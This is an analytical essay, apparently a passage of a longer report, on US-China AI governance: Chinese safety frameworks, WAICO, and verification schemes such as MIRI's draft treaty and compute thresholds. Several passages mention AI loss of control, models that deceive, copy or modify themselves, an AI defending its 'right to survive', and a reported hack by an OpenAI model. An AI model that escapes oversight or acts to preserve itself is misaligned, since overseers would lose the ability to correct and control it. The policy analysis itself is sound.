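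A second explanation is that the companies need allies who disagree with each other. Republicans who distrust regulation may listen to a company that is tough on China, and people who fear extinction may tolerate a company that builds AI if it asks for strict rules. Amodei has said he hopes for a broad nonpartisan coalition, and he lists testing and chip controls among the policies that could hold it together. In his September essay, he agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him telling CBS News that month that he had "a hawkish position on China".

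By December, this had done little to build a coalition. Congress had passed no law giving officials power over private models. Some hawks were not reassured either. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump's view that the US had to win. Shultz made the opposite criticism, accusing Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war.

The simplest explanation is that the executives believe what they say. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces posts by Coxon, who has no wish to flatter them. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this is "not a marketing stunt". He also wrote that many executives sound calmer in the press than they do in private. Amodei was working on the risks of AI in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and in 2023 he told the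 Senate that the United States should secure its AI supply chain, so he has been consistent about both threats. Altman has been less consistent, and OpenAI's March 2025 filing looks much more like lobbying.

These explanations are compatible. A person can sincerely hold a belief that is profitable, and may examine it less carefully because it is. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he would have to reach that conclusion while running a company that depends on the opposite one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

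Sincerity also isn't enough to make the strategy work, because its last step needs the cooperation of the people its earlier steps are meant to hold back. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator whom Stan quotes, objected that Amodei accepts the need to work with China while openly trying to widen the American lead over it. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match or surpass him at his own speciality within a year. Liu wrote that other companies would build the same models even if he stopped working, so he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race". He especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI.

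## How does Chinese official policy join AI safety to opposition to containment?

Chinese officials argue that because AI endangers all countries, no country should hold another back. They oppose containment, meaning the chip controls and alliances the United States uses to slow China's progress, although they seldom name the United States in their texts on AI. Dario Amodei argues roughly the reverse, that a democratic lead over China would make AI safer.

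In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Chinese President Xi Jinping told governments to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In the next sentence he asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase Chinese officials regularly use for American trade restrictions. Later he called for measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, describes this as his first known mention of loss of control as a danger specific to AI.

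### What the documents contain

China has paired AI safety with opposition to containment since at least 18 October 2023, when Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), a day after the United States tightened its chip controls. In its text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called for human control of AI and objected to "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries. The ministry published a longer *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) in July 2025. On the same day, according to CGTN (2026), the government proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

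The more technical documents come from TC260, a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, data and AI. TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) and a second version in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer analysed the second version for the Carnegie Endowment in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). The table also includes an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. Xinhua, the state news agency, summarised the session in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

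| Text | On control of AI | On barriers and blocs |
|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | AI "always remains under human control" | Opposition to "unilateral coercive measures" |
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | A risk of AI "attempting to seize control from humans" | A risk from foreign "technology barriers and export restrictions" |
| Politburo session, April 2025 | "safety, reliability, and controllability" | No complaint about foreign controls; a call to master "high-end microchips" |
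| Action Plan, July 2025 | "safety and controllability", but no mention of loss of control | "reduce and remove technology barriers" |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | "circuit breakers and one-click control" | Supply chain security, among the governance measures |
| Xi's speech, July 2026 | "forestall loss of control" | No "placing one country's security over that of others" |

Framework 1.0 includes both American-style export controls and an AI takeover in its list of risks. It puts the takeover under "ethical risks", beside discrimination and changing views on fertility, and proposes little to prevent it beyond emergency controls for AI in government, infrastructure and other key sectors.

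The second version is more concrete. It adds the circuit breakers, for use in "extreme situations", and an appendix of principles, the first of which is that people keep the final decision. China Daily (2025) reported that the drafters could not rule out AI becoming self-aware and trying to break free of human control. The newspaper also cited Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, who wrote on the regulator's website that the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival as well as national security and social stability.

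Chinese vocabulary makes it easier to join AI safety to opposition to containment. The word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a document on "AI safety" can cover runaway systems, censorship and foreign spies. "Controllable" also has several meanings. Arcesati notes that it may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The Politburo summary uses two of these senses. Xi wanted AI to be controllable in a passage about risk, and he wanted chips and software to be "autonomously controllable", meaning not dependent on foreigners. American negotiators who are promised controllable AI should therefore ask China to specify who will control what.

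### How the argument works

No single text sets out the whole argument, but together they support something like this:

1. AI brings "hard-to-predict risks" that require a global response, as the ministry put it in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023).
2. The rules should therefore be global, with the United Nations as the main channel, and every country should help to write them.
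3. Countries without computing power, data or trained people can't take much part in this.
4. Export controls and closed alliances keep countries behind, and protect one country's security at the expense of others'.
5. So governments that take the danger seriously should remove the barriers and help developing countries get AI.

Chinese official policy treats the shared danger from AI as a reason to end chip restrictions and give developing countries access to AI. Americans usually argue that shared restraint has to wait, because the United States can't safely slow down while China is close behind. Both sides use the danger to humanity to support something their country already wanted.

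China has built an institution around this policy. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO's aim as AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". The founders included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

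Xi called WAICO an answer to the call of the Global South, meaning developing countries. In the same speech he promised those countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years, and a weather-warning system for 30 of them. A week later, in *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that every country may choose its own AI products and "should not be coerced into taking sides". A government under American pressure not to buy Chinese products could cite this statement.

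The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that he then told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". But the Chinese business magazine Caixin described WAICO as an attempt to shape AI governance outside the UN system, according to a summary in China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, sees it as a bid to compete with the United States and to steer developing countries towards Chinese AI. She thinks the offer is more attractive than most of China's similar earlier efforts, because American frontier models are expensive and many countries resent following rules they did not help write.

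The strength of the argument depends on the danger. A country that can't test AI systems has little protection against AI-assisted fraud or hacking, so training and access would make it safer. But if the risk of loss of control comes from building very powerful systems, more chips in more countries could mean more places where it might happen, and in the race models described earlier, extra competitors usually raised the danger.

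Chinese policy on open-source AI has the same problem. In 2023 the ministry wanted AI available to everyone "under open-source terms". In 2025 TC260's experts warned in Framework 2.0 that open models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". The framework's remedy amounts to assessing security flaws more thoroughly, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

A better defence of the Chinese position is that countries won't accept limits on a technology they have never been allowed to use. The bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Chinese proposals include access to AI but not comparable limits on it. The Initiative, the Action Plan and Xi's speech all call for risk assessment and human control, but none would oblige any country, including China, to stop at a particular level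 of capability.

The Initiative also calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security". This wording resembles Olof Palme's "common security", but Palme wanted equal limits on both sides' weapons and arms talks kept separate from other disputes. China has not always kept them separate; in July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

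China has been more flexible on AI. It agreed to official talks in September 2026 while the United States still restricted sales of its most advanced chips, so China demands an end to the restrictions but does not make it a precondition for talks. On 28 September the foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said China was willing to keep exchanging views with the United States on AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He called this integral to a stable wider relationship, based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". When a reporter asked whether a dialogue between two countries was enough to govern AI globally, Guo repeated that the UN should be the main channel.

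### China's own rivalry framing

Xi was less diplomatic at the Politburo session in April 2025. He told the Party's leaders that China must "win superiority in the field of AI", admitted that it was behind in some areas, and called for the state to concentrate national resources on chips and basic software. The passages on chips in the session's summary are quite similar to an American speech about winning. But the summary also mentions "unprecedented risks", early warning systems and AI as a public good for humanity, so it frames AI as both a national contest and a shared risk.

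The American argument for a race usually depends on AGI arriving soon and giving the winner lasting dominance, but the Politburo summary doesn't mention AGI, and much of it is about using AI in industry, science and education. This fits the view of Rendall and colleagues that China has not been racing to superintelligence so far, though Xi may not have wanted to announce such a race in state media.

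China's push for self-reliance is also in some tension with its complaints about barriers. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told large Chinese companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. The same regulator had released Framework 2.0 two days earlier. Beijing apparently wants Washington to lift its restrictions and Chinese companies to manage without American chips. It is reasonable to prepare for a supplier cutting you off, but this policy suggests that lifting the controls would not end the contest.

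China also has export rules. Framework 1.0 tells companies that supply models abroad to comply with export control requirements, a few pages after describing other countries' export restrictions as malicious. By summer 2026, the Chinese government was reportedly considering limiting foreign access to Chinese open models. Arcesati finds it unclear whether officials are worried about unsafe models or about losing valuable know-how.

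Chinese scholars write about both rivalry and cooperation. In *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (2025), Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue of Tongji University say they think the rivalry entered a new stage under Trump, whose AI policy they describe as stripped of ethics and built around national security. They still see considerable room for cooperation on AI safety, technical standards and preventing the spread of intelligent weapons. They would have the two countries manage competition in basic research, work together on risks, and use crisis management in security.

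Qi Haotian (2025), of Peking University, also rejects a simple choice between competing and cooperating in *超越二元论*. He sorts countries' dealings over AI by how large a risk is and how easily people can identify it, which gives four types of relationship, ranging from joint development to an outright race. He argues that when two governments judge the same risk differently, they will also differ in their willingness to cooperate, which makes friction more likely. Loss of control may well cause this problem, since experts disagree so much about how likely it is.

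### What China does at home

China's binding rules on AI have mostly been about speech. Sheehan and Singer call control of politically sensitive content the rules' "core driver", with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. TC260's 2024 security requirements for generative AI are more precise about users' prompts than about risks from the model itself. A company must suspend service to a user who enters three illegal or "unhealthy" prompts in a row, or five in a day, but if a model might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, the company must "pay close attention" and treat it with caution.

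Companies must also register many of their public AI services with the authorities. Framework 1.0 proposed registering any system above a certain level of computing and reasoning power and requiring safeguards throughout its life. That would come closer to a rule about loss of control, but the frameworks are guidance and don't have the force of law.

China tends to turn guidance into technical standards quickly. Four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 drafted a plan for the standards needed to apply it, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Framework 2.0 introduced five levels of risk, from low to "extremely serious", according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Ten days after Framework 2.0 was released, TC260 began recruiting organisations to turn the levels into a formal standard. Sheehan and Singer expect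 China to turn frameworks into standards much faster than the United States does.

In May 2026 three Chinese agencies issued a policy on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Geopolitechs, in *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, describes it as a change from years of focus on content, data and model filings. In July the government added rules on AI ethics and on AI that imitates people. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, reads these rules as a move from broad principles to detailed duties.

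It is unclear whether anyone can yet carry out such duties for the most advanced models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, wrote in its *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026) that defences against AI risks were still exploratory and that testing was becoming harder. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, another of DigiChina's specialists, wrote in July 2026 that China still imposed only "modest requirements" on foundation models, the large general models that other products are built on.

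In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed voluntary commitments to test their models and be more open about safety. Anthropic says that few leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results by 2025. If that is right, there has been little follow-through. Anthropic is a competitor, but others can check its count.

### What Chinese experts have said

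Fear of losing control of AI is homegrown in China, and officials don't express it only to foreigners. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by prominent experts and officials in both countries. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that the default result of an intelligence explosion would "inevitably be catastrophic". Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University compared AI to nuclear technology, which people might have been better off not discovering. Fang Binxing, best known for helping build China's internet censorship system, warned that AI might harm people to defend its own "right to survive".

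The comparison is now dated, and it was limited from the start. Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they could show that influential people in both countries held this fear, but not how many did. They also left competition between the two countries to later research, so someone they cited as fearing an intelligence explosion might still have wanted China to build AGI first.

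More recently, Liang Zheng of Tsinghua complained that governance was falling behind the technology and that the gap in capability between countries was widening, according to Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative*. Like the official texts, he paired a safety problem with an access problem. The day before Xi's speech in July 2026, the Party's main theory journal published an essay on human control of AI. Arcesati reads its idea of control as broader than the one common in Western debates on AI safety, because it includes preserving people's judgement and power as well as preventing a disaster. She is not convinced that China's leaders worry about misaligned AI as safety researchers do.

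### Do Chinese officials mean it?

The cynical reading is easy to support. China would want advanced chips, foreign customers and friends in the Global South even if AI were perfectly safe. Its international proposals are specific about training places and weather systems but vague about control, and the Action Plan doesn't mention loss of control. Schaefer points out that cheap open models give China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology, and talk of safety and fairness helps to sell them.

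The best evidence on the other side is that Chinese officials also discuss the danger when foreigners are not the main audience. Sheehan and Singer note that the regulator released Framework 2.0 during China's cybersecurity week, a week before a UN meeting that would have better suited a diplomatic gesture, and conclude that its main purpose was domestic. Arcesati reports that Xi had already warned about losing control of future technologies at a Politburo study session in January 2026.

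The Party also has a selfish reason to be sincere about AI safety, because an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the Party's. Fear of losing control is probably a more reliable motive than concern for humanity. But it may lead only to off switches and stricter supervision at home, not to limits shared with other countries.

Xiaomeng Lu thinks that Chinese officials treated the safety of foundation models as a distant problem while China's models lagged behind, and have become more serious as those models approach the frontier. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones on benchmarks by about 15% early in 2026 and about 3% in October. Officials may have become more serious because the danger came closer, or because a country with leading models has more to gain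 from looking responsible. The timing fits both explanations, and Lu does not choose between them.

Part of the answer may be that different people write the texts. The foreign ministry drafts the international proposals, which are mostly about access and barriers, while engineers and regulators wrote the frameworks, which include circuit breakers. The regulators could be sincere even if the diplomats use their work to argue against chip controls. Sheehan and Singer think China still gives more weight to development than to risk, "in both rhetoric and practice", but that the growing technical detail may be turning symbolic talk into something real.

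China's actions would show more about its motives than further speeches could. The possible limits on open models are a good test. If regulators keep a powerful model from foreigners but let Chinese companies use it freely, they are probably protecting know-how. They are probably worried about the model itself if they also make the developer fix or withdraw it in China. Even stronger evidence of that worry would be regulators blocking a leading Chinese model because it had failed a test for loss of control, just as an American competitor was about to release its own.

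Washington could also test Beijing's motives by offering to relax some chip controls in exchange for inspections of the data centres that receive the chips. A Chinese government that mainly wanted safety should be interested, while one that mainly wanted chips would ask for the relaxation but object to the inspectors. The result might be unclear, because any government could object to foreign inspectors to protect its secrets. An early and honest warning from Beijing about an accident in a Chinese laboratory would be stronger evidence that it cares about safety, since the warning would embarrass Beijing and give American hawks a new argument for keeping the controls.

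## Can verification make an agreement acceptable to people who distrust China?

Beijing's motives would matter less if Washington could check what Chinese developers were doing. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the usual American reason for not slowing down: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank). His objection is about what China would do, and people who favour verification think they can answer it without persuading him to trust China.

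### The argument from distrust

President Reagan liked to quote a Russian proverb about arms treaties, "trust, but verify". The argument for AI drops the first half:

1. Assume that China will cheat on any agreement if it expects to get away with it.
2. Chinese leaders assume the same about the United States.
3. Both governments therefore want checks that would expose cheating early enough for the other side to respond.
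4. If such checks exist, the agreement doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.
5. So a hawk can accept it without changing his opinion of the Chinese government.

The Cold War offers some support, since agreements that both sides could check tended to hold up better.

Step 5, though, applies only to a hawk who would want restraint if China kept its word. He doesn't have to change his opinion of China. In an assurance game, both sides want restraint if the other complies, so good verification may be all they lack. Verification is much less useful with a government that would rather win than have both sides hold back.

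In May 2025, Steven Adler, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, published *"Contain and verify" is the real endgame of US-China AI competition* in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. He wrote it to reach people who want the United States to win the AI race. Even if the United States built powerful AI first, and safely, he argued, China would still be developing its own. If a later Chinese system could disrupt American nuclear command even occasionally, it would be little comfort that an American system could do the same to China more reliably.

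On this view, winning means keeping China from ever reaching certain capabilities and being able to confirm that it has stopped trying. China wants the same from the United States. A winner would therefore need the same tools to make its victory last as two equals would need for a deal, and Adler thought researchers had badly neglected these tools. When a reader objected that containment would have to bind everyone on Earth, he replied that he partly wanted people who favour a race to see how hard it would be to win one.

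A hawk could instead read the essay as a reason to build a truly dominant lead, since Adler says that China might yield only to one. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends both faster work on verification, for agreements between "mutually distrustful parties", and a longer American lead over China.

### A draft treaty

The most detailed design comes from the research institute MIRI, which starts from the danger to humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a full treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and run its council, each with a veto.

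The treaty limits training by the number of operations, meaning the individual calculations that computers perform to produce a model.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Developers disclose code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

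A separate limit of 10²³ operations covers further training of existing models. These limits are strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

Inspectors can't enforce a limit on calculations unless they know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴, so a smaller cluster would be a poor way to break the ban. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

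Data centres could keep running existing models but not train large new ones. To tell the difference, inspectors could install cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs to see whether the results match. They could also require slow connections between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a model does. Owners would have to switch off any chips that nobody could check.

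The treaty also bans some research, including work on how to train AI more efficiently, train it across scattered small sites, and build better AI chips. To enforce this, officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. The leading AI companies together employ perhaps 5,000 technical staff, which makes the task more manageable.

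A country that suspected another of a violation could request an inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. Violations could lead to sanctions. As a last resort, countries could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, and the others would agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. This is similar to MAIM, but a treaty would define the red line.

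### What works now

Scher and colleagues believe that governments could start on much of this with existing technology, but not all of it.

| Task | Possible now | Difficult or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Finding data centres | Sites with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably find sites with 10,000 | Unclear at 1,000 H100s, and perhaps very difficult below 100 |
| Tracking new chips | The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds | China's growing chip industry |
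| Telling training from inference | Inspectors on site, slow connections, switching chips off | Tamper-resistant controls inside chips, which may take two to five years |
| Checking what existing models do | Companies already watch for some kinds of misuse | Nobody knows how hard thorough checks would be |
| Enforcing the research ban | Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret effort | A few researchers with ordinary computers |

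The estimate of two to five years is for controls that could withstand secret cheating by a capable government. Less secure versions might take months. Until the more secure controls exist, verification mostly means having foreign inspectors in data centres. Governments accept intrusive monitoring in other industries. For example, the United States keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, although these inspectors are American rather than foreign.

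Verification gets harder the longer governments wait. It is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. If companies have already built a model that can automate AI research when an agreement starts, inspectors will have to monitor what people use it for, which will require much more access to private and military computing.

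### Better algorithms weaken the limits

Any limit on operations becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with fewer of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the scores of 179 models on 38 tests onto a single scale. Its central estimate is that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. The plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold, largely because the researchers had only three families of models for estimating how ability grows with computing. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold.

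Suppose some dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations today. The table shows how soon a developer could reach it within the treaty's limits if progress continued at each rate.

| Improvement per year | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Below the ban (10²⁴) | Below all monitoring (10²²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
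| 50× | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

The effect on secret sites is worse, because a site too small to matter when governments signed the treaty could become dangerous without adding chips. A hidden data centre with 1,000 H100s, which intelligence agencies might miss, would need more than three years to perform 10²⁶ operations at the speeds Scher and colleagues assume. After a year of sixfold progress, it could train an equally capable model in about six and a half months, and after two years in about a month.

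*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that the amount of monitored computing must grow over time or be large from the start. The MIRI treaty monitors a large amount from the start, and it bans research on algorithms to keep its computing limits from going out of date. Those limits are the easiest rules for inspectors to check, but they then depend on the research ban, which is the hardest to check.

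Applying the sixfold figure to hidden sites may overstate the problem. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones, so a small secret project might gain less from them than a frontier laboratory would. But AI that speeds up AI research would make the problem worse, and a single discovery can equal years of ordinary progress.

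In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier. The Dominance Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both set their threshold at 10²⁶, so neither would have covered most of the year's Claude models.

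Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, warned that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss powerful models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that reliance on this threshold had left the Hugging Face incident, the hack by an OpenAI model in July, outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June, although the company expects the change to affect it more than most of its competitors.

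MIRI's ban starts at 10²⁴ operations, so it would probably still cover frontier models, but for less time. If a dangerous model now takes 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶, sixfold progress a year would bring it below the ban's threshold in about 15 months instead of 31.

On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" allows for the largest models to have used more than 10²⁶. That is a fair reading of Anthropic's statement, but a treaty has to stop even the dangerous models that take the least computing power to train.

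Companies could also adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that Kaplan (2026) discusses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. This loss measures how well a model has learned the patterns in text before later stages of training. Better pretraining algorithms lower the loss, so such limits would capture some of the progress that operation counts miss. They would not capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning, and inspectors can measure the loss only of models they know about.

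### What hawks would object to

China could hide chips at secret sites from the start, and an offer of asylum does little for a whistleblower who can't leave the country. Scher and colleagues answer that agencies would combine satellite images, sales records, electricity use, interviews and spying, so a cheat would have to evade all of them. This seems convincing for a project large enough to compete at today's frontier. For small sites, the argument depends on how quickly algorithms improve despite the research ban.

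People who distrust China may fear that inspections would enable espionage. Chinese inspectors would enter American data centres, and the coalition's technical staff would have to pass everything they learned to both governments. The treaty forbids inspectors to carry away data and lets sensitive sites use more automated checks. Approved training runs could use only listed methods, so they would reveal few new ideas. American inspectors would also enter Chinese data centres, which hawks should value. Still, Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information, and a stolen model could be damaging if the agreement later collapsed.

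Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". It would also end much of the current export control system, because members could normally buy AI chips from each other as long as inspectors tracked the chips. Washington could still veto sales of chipmaking machines.

They defend this by arguing that the American lead is worth little. They estimated in 2025 that if the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and they think even a 10% chance of extinction justifies a halt. Someone who puts that chance at 1% has no reason to agree, and better inspections would not change his mind. In the two-state model, if the risk is low enough, a state does better by racing even when its rival is certain to hold back.

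Enforcement would be weak because the council needs consensus to approve an inspection, and at first it has only two members. China could therefore veto an inspection of a Chinese site, much as the Soviet Union could have done under Molotov's 1946 proposal. It would also have a say in choosing the inspectors.

This is a serious flaw for anyone who expects China to cheat. The treaty partly makes up for it by letting the United States use its own intelligence and take Protective Actions without waiting for the council, which reviews them afterwards. A veto would also be a warning sign. But if the next step is a strike on a nuclear-armed country, the United States might choose not to act on its suspicions.

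A country could also leave, as North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The MIRI treaty requires a departing country to give a year's notice and to surrender or disable its large clusters, but a government that has decided to race may ignore both requirements. Because the treaty lets countries keep their chips, one that broke the agreement could begin training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might delay it by another decade, but people would lose the services that AI already provides.

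*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes another answer, by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Under his "Plan A", each country would hold switches that could disable the other's new data centres. They might also build data centres in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. He estimates that about 99% of AI computing is in large sites that countries could declare. Unlike MIRI, he would let development continue, with several companies and countries at similar levels. His plan is more credible than a threat to bomb Beijing's suburbs, but a hawk would have to accept China's ability to disable new American data centres.

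### Proposals that need less

A government could begin with much smaller steps. MIRI's staged plan starts with a joint declaration, early exchanges of information and a promise not to be first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. Limits on training come only in the third stage. The channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing discussed in 2026 belongs among these early steps.

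Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power and let independent auditors check the figures. Companies would then shift computing from making models more capable to serving customers and doing safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, and they would use that time to negotiate something more durable. In a fuller version, Dean and Larsen (2026) accept that their basic audit is too weak for a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but they think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

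Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that a binding agreement is possible now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, he recommends "AI safety in parallel" (Sheehan, 2026). Each country would make its own AI safer to protect its own people, whatever the other country does, and officials would exchange methods for detecting dangerous abilities. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

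Sheehan does not rely on trust either. An American official can't take a Chinese colleague's word that China tests for a particular danger, but a long technical conversation usually shows whether the colleague has thought about it. This is useful evidence of competence but, as Sheehan accepts, weak evidence of conduct, because the people who understand a risk best may also be the ones taking it.

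He also insists that Washington should not trade chips for promises on safety, since China won't do good safety work if it agrees half-heartedly. He is probably right about research and testing, which depend on effort that nobody can inspect. But it doesn't matter much whether China willingly accepts a limit on the size of training runs if inspectors can count the chips and check how they are used.

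Center for American Progress wanted the two governments to discuss loss of control directly in September. It proposed five results:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent warnings
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat"
- a working group on slowing frontier development
- a commitment to publish research on controlling AI
- a joint statement by the two presidents

The think tank bases its case on self-interest. The Chinese Communist Party probably thinks it can manage Chinese companies, so it has most reason to fear uncontrolled AI from an American company that is rushing. The think tank proposes that the United States publish at least some safety research even if China publishes none, because safer Chinese models also protect Americans.

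China also distrusts the United States. Before the talks, Chinese state television argued in a post that the United States should investigate companies such as Anthropic, and submit them to outside audits, before asking China to restrict its models. The Center for American Progress thought this demand was less difficult than it sounded. American models already faced a secret licensing system that exempted Chinese open models, and an Illinois law requires independent audits from 2028. But China would have little reason to trust a secret system, and it would learn from an Illinois audit only what the auditor made public.

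| Proposal | Limits on development | What a hawk has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's treaty | Bans on large training runs and some research | Inspectors and spies would catch China cheating in time |
| Plan A | Development continues under supervision | Each side's switches would work, and only when they should |
| Audited disclosures | A cap on computing for capabilities research | Auditors could see through false records |
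| Talks on loss of control | None at first | China's leaders fear losing control too |
| Safety in parallel | None | Safer Chinese AI is good for Americans |

The last two are much easier for a hawk to accept, because they leave the United States free to race. For the same reason, both countries would still be under pressure to cut corners. Sheehan says his approach may not be enough. If AI is already speeding up AI research, governments may discover that with little time left to negotiate anything stronger.

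### Has anyone changed sides?

None of these proposals names a China hawk whom verification has won over. Dario Amodei, a self-described China hawk, may be the nearest example. He came to accept the idea of a pause if China joined a verifiable freeze. He didn't trust China any more than before, as the argument from distrust would predict. But he already feared losing control of AI, so his example is weak evidence about hawks who don't.

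Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defends talks in terms a hawk might use. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her telling a San Francisco audience that dialogue is "how we get visibility into where China is going". She warned that officials who refuse to talk cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

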